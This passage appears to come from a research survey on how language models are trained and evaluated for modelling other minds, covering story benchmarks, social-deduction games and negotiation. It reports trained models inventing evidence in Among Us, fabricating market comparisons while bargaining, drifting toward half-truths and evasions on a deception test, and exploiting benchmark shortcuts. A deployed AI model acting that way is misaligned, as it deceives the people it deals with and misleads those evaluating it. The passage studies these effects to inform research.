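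Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, go further in specifying what the next state contains. In their opening example, somebody moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only the mug would expect her to go to the cabinet, as in a false-belief test. Fei and Zhao therefore divide the state of the world into a physical part $s^{phy}$ and a mental part $s^{ment}$, and divide an action in the same way, into what a person visibly does and what they mean by it. The model has to predict both parts of the next state:

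$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p\left(s^{phy}_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{phy}_t\right)\, p\left(s^{ment}_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{phy}_t, a^{ment}_t\right)$$

Only the second factor includes what the person means. If Alice wants to comfort Bob, her wish has no physical effect until she speaks or walks over to him, but it does affect what Bob feels when she does. Both factors depend on the whole current state $s_t$, because people's existing beliefs and goals also influence what happens physically.

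Their system, MENTIS, follows this scheme by prompting an existing model in stages. The model describes the current state, works out what the person in question can observe, and predicts the result of each of six possible actions. It then scores the results for whether they are physically possible, fit the person's beliefs and goals, and are socially appropriate, and a fixed rule picks the best. Fei and Zhao tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 scenes from text, pictures and video:

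| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Choosing from the options without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Chain of thought | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six chains of thought | 77.9 |
| Structured description of the current state | 82.6 |
| Full procedure | 87.9 |
| Full procedure without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full procedure without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

The gain was largest in scenes about relations between people, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.5 with a direct answer to 92.9 with the full procedure. Fei and Zhao conclude that a model needs explicit mental states to predict human decisions. This conclusion is too strong, since an ordinary chain of thought scored almost as well as the full procedure without mental states, and models could already answer many questions with neither. Taking out the mental states also removes information a model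 would normally use. But it clearly helps to write them down, even for models released in 2026.

To find the weakest stage, the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct result of one stage at a time. Its score rose by 3.5 points when it was given correct predictions of the next state, and by 2.8 points when it was given a correct description of the current state. So predicting how a situation would change was somewhat harder for the model than describing the situation.

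Foresee and Act and MENTIS both guide an existing model while it is in use, without changing its weights, so they can't show that predicting the next social state is a good training signal. They do show that current models can produce more knowledge about minds than they use by default. Similarly, Mistral's attention heads held information about Noor's belief that often failed to affect its answers.

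### Checking the forecast against a person

In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (October 2026), Jiang and Wang criticised how researchers test such systems. A negotiation assistant may get a good deal without predicting the other side's response, so its success doesn't show that its model of people is accurate. They set three conditions for a direct test: the system or the experimenter chooses the action, a real person responds, and the researchers compare that response with a forecast made from information available beforehand.

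A review examined 113 works published since 1999. Of the 106 with a classifiable evaluation, 40 mainly measured success at a task, 32 predicted what followed actions in recorded data, and 25 tested judgments of what somebody currently thought or felt. In the other nine, real people responded to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, but only two of those scored a proper forecast. One predicted how learners would respond in an educational game, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. None of the 25 works on language models included an experiment that combined real people's responses, an action chosen by the system or experimenter, and a scored proper forecast.

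Both proposals above are among those 25. In Zhou and colleagues' conversations, the partner was always GPT-4o. In Fei and Zhao's scenes, fictional characters make the decisions, and the human score of 98.5 comes from people answering the same multiple-choice questions.

Recorded conversations can't fully replace the missing test because of the difference Pearl draws between association and intervention. People often make concessions in a negotiation when they already expect an agreement, so a model trained on transcripts will learn that agreement tends to follow concessions. It won't learn from this whether a concession would help with an opponent who is about to walk out. In Jiang and Wang's notation, the model learns $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the probability of a response $Y$ after history $h$ and action $a$, but choosing what to say requires $P(Y \mid h, do(a))$. Gandhi and colleagues' model has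 learned only the first probability, since the people who wrote the dialogues chose every line that came before a reply.

The audit could be biased because one author, who knew the hypothesis, classified all the works. However, a second author checked the decisive cases without seeing those classifications and identified the same two studies. Both turned up only in a late, targeted search, so the audit may well have missed others. Its 25 language-model works also don't include the studies that train on users' messages.

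Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would fill the gap. At a fixed point in a negotiation with a real person, the system would choose at random between conceding one item and repeating its offer with a justification. Before the choice, a model would forecast the chance that the person would accept after each message. If its forecasts were more accurate than those of a model given only the conversation and those of a model given only which message the system sent, it would have learned something about how this person's response depends on what the system says.

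Companies that run products like the one in *CharacterFlywheel* could readily run such a test, because they already choose the messages, record how people react and train networks to forecast the reactions. They would need to pick at random between candidate messages and score the forecasts on reactions kept out of training. But accurate forecasts wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In the educational game, a model that predicted learners' responses better led to a teaching policy that earned less reward.

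## Rewarding correct guesses about what others know or hide

Checking forecasts against real people takes time and money. In an invented story or a game, a program can check a guess about another agent immediately, because it has a record of what each character saw or which role each player holds. Long or evasive replies can get undeserved credit from a judge model, but not from this kind of check. Several groups have therefore trained models on checkable answers, some using questions about stories and others using games.

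### Generating stories with known answers

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that generates false-belief stories with questions and correct answers. It builds each story from basic actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple or telling somebody something in private. The researchers coded how each action changes the scene and what each character then believes, so the program can produce the answers without a language model. If Beth salts the apple while Anne is out of the kitchen, the program records that Beth knows about the salt and Anne doesn't. It can also work out whether Anne thinks that Charles knows.

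Characters can also watch an action in secret or miss one because they are looking at their phones. Earlier story generators assumed that everyone present saw every action and knew that the others had seen it too.

When the program had characters enter, leave and move objects at random, their beliefs never differed in at least 78% of the stories, so a model could answer every question about those stories without tracking each character's beliefs separately. Sclar and colleagues suspect that much ordinary text, such as news articles, has the same weakness. People don't write stories at random, so the figure doesn't apply to a real corpus, but it fits the idea that differences in belief rarely matter for predicting the next word.

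ExploreToM therefore searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It starts with part of a story, adds three actions at a time, and questions the model about each candidate. It then continues from the candidate $s$ with the lowest score:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The other term is a penalty of at most 0.1 for stories that are unlikely to end up with the required number of characters and events. Suppose the model gets 40% of the questions about one candidate right, and 80% of that candidate's random continuations meet the requirements. The candidate's score is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. Lower scores are better, so the search ranks it above a candidate on which the model gets 60% right.

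With the hardest combinations of actions, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. These figures come from stories selected because the model failed them, so they don't measure how often it fails in general. Generating many stories with the same amount of computing and keeping the hardest ones produced a set only 2 points easier, so the search itself added little.

GPT-4o did better on questions where the characters' beliefs differed (58%) than on questions that every character would answer the same way (37%). On most other tests, models have done better on questions about facts than on questions about beliefs. The search may have caused the reversal, since it tends to select any question the model gets wrong, including questions about facts.

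A language model can then rewrite the bare plot as ordinary prose, but this makes the program's answer key less reliable. In a human check of 100 questions, the key was right for 99% of the bare plots and 89% of the rewritten ones.

### What fine-tuning on the stories gained

Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 79,700 questions, some about bare plots and some about rewritten stories, then gave it five existing tests:

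| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (longer stories, scored from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The model improved most on the tests that most resemble its training data, ExploreToM. ToMi's stories consist entirely of people entering, leaving and moving objects, and ExploreToM includes all three actions. The model did not improve on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, because FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and they had trained the model on texts of at most 300.

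This was supervised fine-tuning, so the loss was the same as in pretraining. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of training stories in which characters' beliefs differed, and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. The prediction loss can therefore teach a model to answer ToMi's questions when the training text contains enough cases of differing beliefs. This supports the view that models learn little about minds from ordinary text because such cases are rare in it.

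### Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of question

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has improved models' reasoning on problems unlike those in training. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether questions about beliefs would have a similar effect. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a chain of thought and then an answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right format. They trained seven models, one for each combination of ExploreToM, FANToM and Hi-ToM, with 900 questions from each set. Here are the scores of five models, in per cent, with familiar kinds of question in bold:

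| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM, two choices | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| ExploreToM | **85.1** | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| FANToM, two choices | 54.4 | **91.5** | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | **82.9** | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| All three | **81.1** | **92.0** | **81.2** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

In this table, scores rose by about 24 to 65 points on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, no score rose by more than 3 points and several fell. Training on ExploreToM, for example, lowered the score on FANToM's two-choice questions from 27% to 14.5%. None of the seven models had trained on OpenToM, and they all scored between 57% and 62% on it.

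The two FANToM columns are the most revealing because they use the same conversations. In one, the model chooses between two answers. In the other, it lists everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question. A model that had learned to track who heard what should improve at both. Training on the two-choice questions raised the score on those questions from 27% to 91.5% but slightly lowered the score on lists. A list takes several judgements, so a small gain on the two-choice questions might not improve the list score, but a gain this large should. Some of the gain may also come from reversing a bias, because the untrained model scored below chance on the two-choice questions.

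Hi-ToM gave a further sign of shortcuts. Its questions nest up to four beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Each extra belief should make a question harder.

| Trained on questions with | One belief | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| One to three beliefs | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
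| Four beliefs only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The model trained on questions with one to three nested beliefs did best on questions with four, which were not in its training data. A person who can follow four nested beliefs can also follow one, but training the model only on four nearly halved its score on the simplest questions.

Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models exploited patterns in the stories, but don't say which. One possible pattern appears in the tangerine story, where the characters leave the room one at a time and the answer is where the tangerine was when the first of the four, Chloe, left. The more people a question names, the earlier the first of them is likely to have left. A model could therefore do well on the longest questions by favouring places mentioned early in the story, but this would fail on questions about one person.

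The published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), adds that scores on unfamiliar tests sometimes rose, but at unpredictable points in training and without a matching rise on other unfamiliar tests. Researchers who saved the model at one of those points could easily mistake the fluctuation for a general skill.

Sclar and colleagues' fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories raised the Hi-ToM score by 29 points, while Sarangi and Salam's training on ExploreToM lowered it by 7. Sarangi and Salam used a different model and about a ninetieth as many questions, so their experiment can't rule out that more varied training would transfer. *ToM-Synth* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from synthetic data built from 6,912 structured social units. Performance kept improving with more data, and scores in maths, science and logic also rose.

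### High scores without written reasoning

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The supervised fine-tuning trained models to give only the correct answer, without a chain of thought.

| Model | Four nested beliefs | Hi-ToM | ToMi |
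|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 46% | 69% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, no extra training | 24% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuning | 88% | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 29% | 52% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 94% | 87% | 81% |

Without writing out any steps, a model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-4o by about 40 points on questions that people find very hard. The questions therefore probably don't require anything like human reasoning about nested beliefs. None of these models had trained on ToMi, but its stories have much the same structure as the training stories.

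Rewarding correct answers affected the written reasoning of small and larger models differently. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. A long-input version of a 7-billion-parameter model kept writing out who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues removed the conclusions from this reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score on questions about four nested beliefs rose from 31% to 77%. The reasoning therefore contained useful information about the answers even without its conclusions.

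Short responses don't prove that a model has stopped tracking beliefs, since the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found work without any written steps. But a model that tracks beliefs internally would get the same reward as one that has learned a rule about early locations. Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to teach the answers better than fine-tuning does. Its clearest advantage was that it preserved the models' ability at mathematics, whereas fine-tuning reduced their scores on a standard maths test to almost zero.

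*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* finds that accidental patterns alone can yield up to 99% accuracy on theory-of-mind training tasks. Questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable to such shortcuts, more so than questions about intentions, because many of them only require tracking objects. This complicates reward design, because beliefs about an object's location are also the easiest mental states for a program to check.

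*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) offers a more favourable account of reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. It suggests that they use their existing ways of reasoning about minds more reliably, rather than having learned new ones. If so, pretraining would supply most of the ability and the reward would make it more dependable. This doesn't conflict with the finding that training on 900 questions about beliefs can teach a narrow trick.

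### Listening and speaking in a hidden-role game

Unlike the characters in these stories, partners and opponents in a game can react to the model, and it needs to understand them. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while an impostor tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room. When somebody reports a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate is left.

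A model that learns only from wins and losses gets little feedback on what it said. A crewmate may identify the impostor and lose anyway, or accuse the wrong player and win because the others voted correctly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, they measure each living crewmate's probability of voting for each player, without affecting the game.

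The listening signal trains a crewmate to identify the impostor $q$ from everything it has seen and heard, $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

where $\pi(q \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the crewmate gives to voting for the impostor. The speaking signal rewards a message for increasing the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates:

$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t), \qquad r_{\text{speak}} = B_t - B_{t'}$$

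Here $k$ stands for each living crewmate, and $t'$ is the poll just before the message.

Suppose Blue is the impostor, and Green saw Blue leave the room where Pink later found a body. Yellow was elsewhere. Green reports this, and Blue responds by accusing Green. With invented probabilities, the polls might look like this:

| Poll | Green suspects Blue | Pink suspects Blue | Yellow suspects Blue | Sum | Change |
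|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | |
| After Green's report | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | +0.5 |
| After Blue's accusation | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

Green earns a speaking reward of 0.5. Pink's listening loss starts at −ln 0.3, or 1.20, falls to 0.51 after Green's report and rises to 0.92 after Blue's accusation. Training pushes Pink to give Blue a higher probability in all three situations, so Pink should gradually learn which observations and messages to trust. The researchers reverse the speaking reward when they train an impostor, so Blue would earn 0.3 for spreading doubt.

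A vote is a single token, so the listening loss has the same form as next-word prediction. But the rules of the game determine the right token, whereas in pretraining it is whatever the writer put next. The speaking reward has no counterpart in pretraining, because it depends on how others respond to the model's own words. It also needs listeners whose probabilities a program can read. With people, someone would have to ask for their estimates after every message.

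### What the crewmates learned

Sarkar and colleagues trained RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before this training, it and a 7-billion-parameter version each won less than 20% of games. Reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks raised the win rate considerably, and adding both signals doubled the resulting rate. The researchers then trained impostors to beat the crewmates, and crewmates to beat those impostors, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

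Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the listening loss. Without it, even a model that could already identify impostors soon lost that ability and voted for each player with equal probability. Adding the speaking reward made relatively little difference, because models trained to listen already tended to tell other players who the impostor might be.

The listening task may not require much understanding of other players, though, since a crewmate who witnesses a murder can identify the impostor without inferring anyone's intentions. After training only on this task, in games with random moves, a model with 169 million parameters identified the impostor 60% of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 65% of the time. If the task depended on subtle inferences about others' intentions, one would expect a larger gap.

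The models also found ways to win without discussing anything. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking, so only the impostor talked and everybody voted against it. In other runs they all waited in the starting room and ejected whoever left. Both tricks won nearly every game against an impostor that hadn't adapted to them. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so the others had to work with a partner that wouldn't learn the trick. They also penalised the models for departing too far from their original language, because otherwise the discussions turned into random tokens.

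In the final version, crewmates made accusations and cited evidence, such as which player had been leaving the room where the body was, but they often invented the evidence. The speaking reward encourages this because it measures only whether the others move towards the right answer. Green gets the same reward for inventing a sighting of Blue as for reporting a real one if the others find both equally convincing. Crewmates therefore benefit from accusing the right player, even if their evidence is false. Sarkar and colleagues call this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

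### Rewarding only the win

The signals in *Among Us* were designed for one game. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, asked what a model can learn across several games when it is rewarded simply for winning, apart from a penalty for malformed moves. They trained Qwen3 models on three games:

- In *Werewolves*, four villagers have to find two werewolves.
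- In *Undercover*, two of six players have a slightly different secret word from the rest.
- In *Insider*, one player in a guessing game secretly knows the answer.

They kept back three other hidden-role games for testing. In *Spyfall*, one player doesn't know the location that the others share. In *Resistance*, two spies sabotage missions, and in *Chameleon*, one player has to bluff about a word they don't know.

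The models first learned from turns played by stronger models that went on to win. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained controlled one player, with fixed copies of its earlier self as teammates and Gemma 3 27B on the other side. The researchers replayed each starting position eight times and rewarded the model for doing better than its own average from that position. These are the win rates of the 4-billion-parameter model against Gemma:

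| Stage | Three training games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Fine-tuning on winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitating winners helped only in the games those winners had played, while reinforcement learning also helped in new games. But the 54.4% win rate in new games overstates the typical gain, because He and colleagues picked the point in training where the model did best in those games. A second run with the same settings had fallen to 38.1% by that point. Ten shorter runs, all evaluated at a fixed point, averaged 45.8%, about 6 points above fine-tuning. Training the main run for longer raised its win rate to 85.6% in the training games but lowered it to 44.7% in the new ones.

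Sarkar and colleagues found that rewarding wins alone did little to teach a model to identify the impostor. The later experiment started with a more capable model that had already imitated good play. It also compared repeated games from the same position, which gives a clearer signal about which choices helped. Rewarding wins alone can therefore teach some social play, but probably only to a model that already sometimes wins for the right reasons.

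Results against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that the model had never trained with, separate two kinds of skill. These figures cover all six games:

| Task | Opponent | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden players | Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Find the hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Stay hidden | Gemma 3 27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Stay hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

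The model was equally good at finding hidden players against the new opponent, but what it had learned about staying hidden seems to have been specific to Gemma. A high score against one partner may therefore reflect knowledge of that partner's habits, which is in a sense a model of another agent, rather than a general understanding of what makes people suspicious.

Even the gains in finding hidden players may have more to do with coordination than with inference. In one game of *Werewolves*, a villager said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this word for word, then all four voted out a werewolf. Across the six games, the share of speeches that nearly copied an earlier one rose from 19% to 43%. Voting together helps players win, and repeating a teammate is an easy way to coordinate votes. But the model also became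 better at choosing targets, since the share of its votes cast for a hidden player rose from 47% to 64% in the new games.

He and colleagues also tested the model outside the games, on AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after fine-tuning to 31% at the end of reinforcement learning, but half-truths and evasions rose from 27% to 45%, and truthful answers didn't increase. In the games, the model had similarly shifted from false statements that others could disprove towards accusing players it knew to be innocent. So some of what it learned carried over to conversation, but not in a way a developer would want.

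### Checking a guess by the opponent's next move

All these rewards rely on a program with access to the hidden answer. In an actual negotiation, nobody supplies the other side's lowest acceptable price, even afterwards. *EpiAgent* (2026) avoids this problem by rewarding a guess about an opponent according to how well it predicts what the opponent does next.

The method has two stages. The model first writes down a guess $\hat{z}$ about the opponent, for example that they are patient and won't go below $60, and then uses it to choose an action. After the opponent responds, the guess earns

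$$r = \log p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z, \hat{z})$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is what the model observes next, $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ is the model's own action and $z$ is its own private information. The same language model calculates the probability. Training alternates between improving the guesses with this reward and improving the actions with the reward from the game.

Suppose a model playing poker has just bet and is guessing what kind of opponent it faces. It expects a call with probability 0.9 if the opponent calls too often, and 0.3 if the opponent is cautious. When the opponent does call, the guess "calls too often" earns −0.11 and the guess "cautious" earns −1.20. These probabilities are invented, but they show how behaviour can support one guess without proving it. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded chains of thought in almost the same way, except that here the opponent is responding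 to the model's own move.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by self-play on price bargaining and on five rounds of Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards. In the prompt, they secretly assigned each player one of three bargaining styles or four poker styles. During training, the model became better at identifying its opponent's style, although it never received the correct answer.

Rewarding the guesses also improved play. As the seller in bargaining, EpiAgent averaged 0.32 across five kinds of opponent, on a scale where 0 is the seller's lowest acceptable price and 1 is its target price. A version that still wrote down guesses but received no reward for them averaged 0.20. In poker, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the averages were 0.09 with the reward and 0.03 without it.

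To check that the model was using its guesses, the researchers replaced them with a random style or the true one, without any further training:

| Guess about the opponent | Bargaining, buyer | Bargaining, seller | Poker, one seat | Poker, other seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Correct | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

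Better guesses led to better results in every column, though for the seller the model's own guess was barely better than a random one. Riemer and colleagues found this link between prediction and action missing in Mixtral and Llama 2. The experiment changes a written description, so it doesn't show whether the network also has an internal representation of its opponent that affects its moves.

The model might also earn this reward through a shortcut. Besides naming the opponent's style, it writes a sentence or two about their strategy, and any wording that makes the next message easier to predict earns more. It could repeat the opponent's favourite phrases without understanding what they want. But the model got better at identifying styles, which suggests that it learned more than this shortcut.

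An opponent's style is also one of the easier things to infer, because it shows in nearly every move, as a chess player's skill does. A mistaken belief may affect only one move and disappear when somebody corrects it. The same reward could in principle favour correct guesses about such beliefs, but the researchers tested only these two games. In both, the prompt listed the possible styles for the model.

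## Training through negotiation and conversation

EpiAgent received a separate reward for its guesses about an opponent, but most models that learn to negotiate are scored only on the result, by a program or a judge model at the end of the conversation. Working out what the partner wants helps them only if it leads to a better result.

### What a correct guess is worth

Suppose a model and its partner have to divide a book and a hat. The model values the book at 6 points and the hat at 4. Half of all partners value the book at 8 and the hat at 2, and the other half value the hat at 8 and the book at 2. The model may make one offer. The partner accepts if they get at least 5 points, and otherwise both sides get nothing. The model would earn these points:

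| The model asks for | Partner prefers the book | Partner prefers the hat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the book | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Always the hat | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Whichever the partner wants less | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Knowing the partner's preferences raises the model's average score from 3 points to 5. If partners sometimes hint at what they want, a model that uses the hints will score more points, and reinforcement learning will make it more likely to use them.

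But suppose the rules allow a second offer. A model that always asks for the book, and then for the hat if the partner refuses, also averages 5 points without having to guess anything about its partner. A higher score alone therefore can't show that a model has learned to understand its partners.

### SocialRL's six tasks

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, present SocialRL, a method for training a model to bargain on a user's behalf. They applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small assistant model, in six tasks:

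- In Deal or No Deal, two players with private values divide books, hats and balls.
- In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.
- In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, including salary and workplace.
- In Craigslist and Marketplace, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item.
- In Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times.

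The model gets one reward between 0 and 1 when the conversation ends. In the price tasks, the buyer's reward is

$$r_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{p_{\max} - p_{\text{deal}}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

On Craigslist, $p_{\max}$ is the listing price and $p_{\min}$ is the buyer's private target. If a seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer hopes to pay $209, a deal at $242 earns a reward of 0.5, and any deal at or below $209 earns 1. When the two sides divide items or settle contract terms, the reward depends on how the deal compares with a fair and efficient one for the same pair of players, because some pairs have more to disagree about than others.

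Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task:

| Task | Before training | After training | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.767 | 0.985 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.702 |
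| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

On average, the six small models matched GPT-5.1, though GPT-5.5 did better.

Many of the gains came from tactics that require little insight into the seller. Opening low and hiding one's limit work on almost any seller, since every seller wants a higher price. In Marketplace, the untrained model's opening offer averaged 96% of the most it could pay, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. After training, the average fell to 36%, and the model almost never revealed its limit. In one Craigslist game, the untrained model opened at its target of $209 and paid the full $275. The trained one opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190.

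Guessing the other side's priorities matters more when there are several items or terms to trade. In those games, scores rose by only 0.03 to 0.12, compared with 0.27 and 0.66 in the price tasks, partly because the untrained model was already close to GPT-5.5. Even in these games, the changes that Hua and colleagues describe mostly concern the model's own interests. For example, it stopped giving up its most valuable items after a refusal, and as a worker it got its preferred workplace in about 70% of agreements instead of 39%.

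If the model had learned a general skill at understanding partners, training on one task should have helped with the others. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but both tasks involve haggling over a price. Calendar training lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. The best evidence of a broader skill is that Job Interview training raised scores in Calendar and in both item-dividing games by 0.03 to 0.07.

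The model also learned to bluff. The researchers fine-tuned it on example negotiations before reinforcement learning on Craigslist. After this fine-tuning, about 30% of its messages mentioned the market or comparable items. The task supplies no such information, so the model had made up some of these comparisons. Like the invented sightings in *Among Us*, made-up comparisons can earn a reward if the partner believes them.

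The fine-tuning was necessary because the untrained model offered less than its target in only 3% of Craigslist games, so reinforcement learning had few examples of this tactic to reward. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of models trained as sellers, likewise argues that reinforcement learning shifts a model towards strategies it already has. If so, negotiation training may depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining about how people bargain.

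### Predicting the reply to an offer

In the example with the book and the hat, the model has to know that the partner prefers the book and predict that the partner would refuse the hat. If the partner would settle for 2 points, the model should keep the book for itself.

Hua and colleagues measured these abilities separately. Before training, the model correctly inferred the partner's private preferences 62% of the time and predicted the partner's next action about 54% of the time. They conclude that it could often infer what the partner wanted without being able to predict what the partner would do. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing may succeed more often at one task than the other.

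The researchers then asked the model to write down three things at every turn: what the partner wants, what it will do itself, and how the partner will respond. They call these steps infer, act and anticipate. Prompting the untrained model to write them lowered its score in all four tasks that they tested. So they had GPT-5.2 produce examples of negotiations with these steps written out, and fine-tuned the small model on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy only on the actions:

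| Task | Untrained | Untrained, prompted for the steps | Trained on actions | Trained on all the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

This experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss as pretraining. But GPT-5.2's text included explicit guesses about the partner that ordinary negotiation transcripts leave out. Sap and colleagues had hoped such annotation would help, and a stronger model can now write it cheaply.

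Training on all the steps raised accuracy at predicting the next action by about 30 points, while accuracy at inferring preferences rose only to between 63% and 71%. The trained models that predicted their partner's actions better also negotiated better, but inferring preferences better had little relationship to negotiating better. This doesn't prove that better predictions caused the better deals, because a model that makes clear, firm offers may get replies that are easier to predict.

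Much larger models can also fail to benefit from information about a partner's preferences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed models identified these priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the list, the seller got a worse deal and the buyer a better one than when neither side had it. This happened because the seller often used the list to accommodate the buyer.

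The first price that either side named predicted the final agreement much better than the two sides' actual priorities did. Agreements were no more efficient when the models had to state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Cosentino and colleagues see this as a failure of strategy rather than of modelling the partner.

Hua and colleagues attribute similar behaviour in leading models to assistant training, which rewards openness and agreement. Rewarding a model for its own side's result could correct this habit without improving its understanding of others. The model would gain functional theory of mind, but its knowledge about its partner would have come from earlier training.

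### One model in every role

Few conversations end in a price that a program can score. Zhou and colleagues tested Foresee and Act on *SOTOPIA* (2023), a set of simulated conversations that covers more varied situations and uses a language model as the judge. In one scenario, Sophia wants to sell her apples for $2.00 a pound and Mia wants to buy them for $1.50.

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single model learns by playing every character in a conversation. When the characters are Sophia and Mia, Qwen2.5-7B writes a message for each of them at every turn, using the conversation so far and that character's private role. Both messages are then added to the conversation together, so neither is a reply to the other. After at most five turns each, GPT-5 scores both characters on seven criteria, such as reaching their goals, keeping their secrets and preserving the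 relationship. Each character's total score is the reward for the messages the model wrote in that role, and the messages from both roles are used to train the same network.

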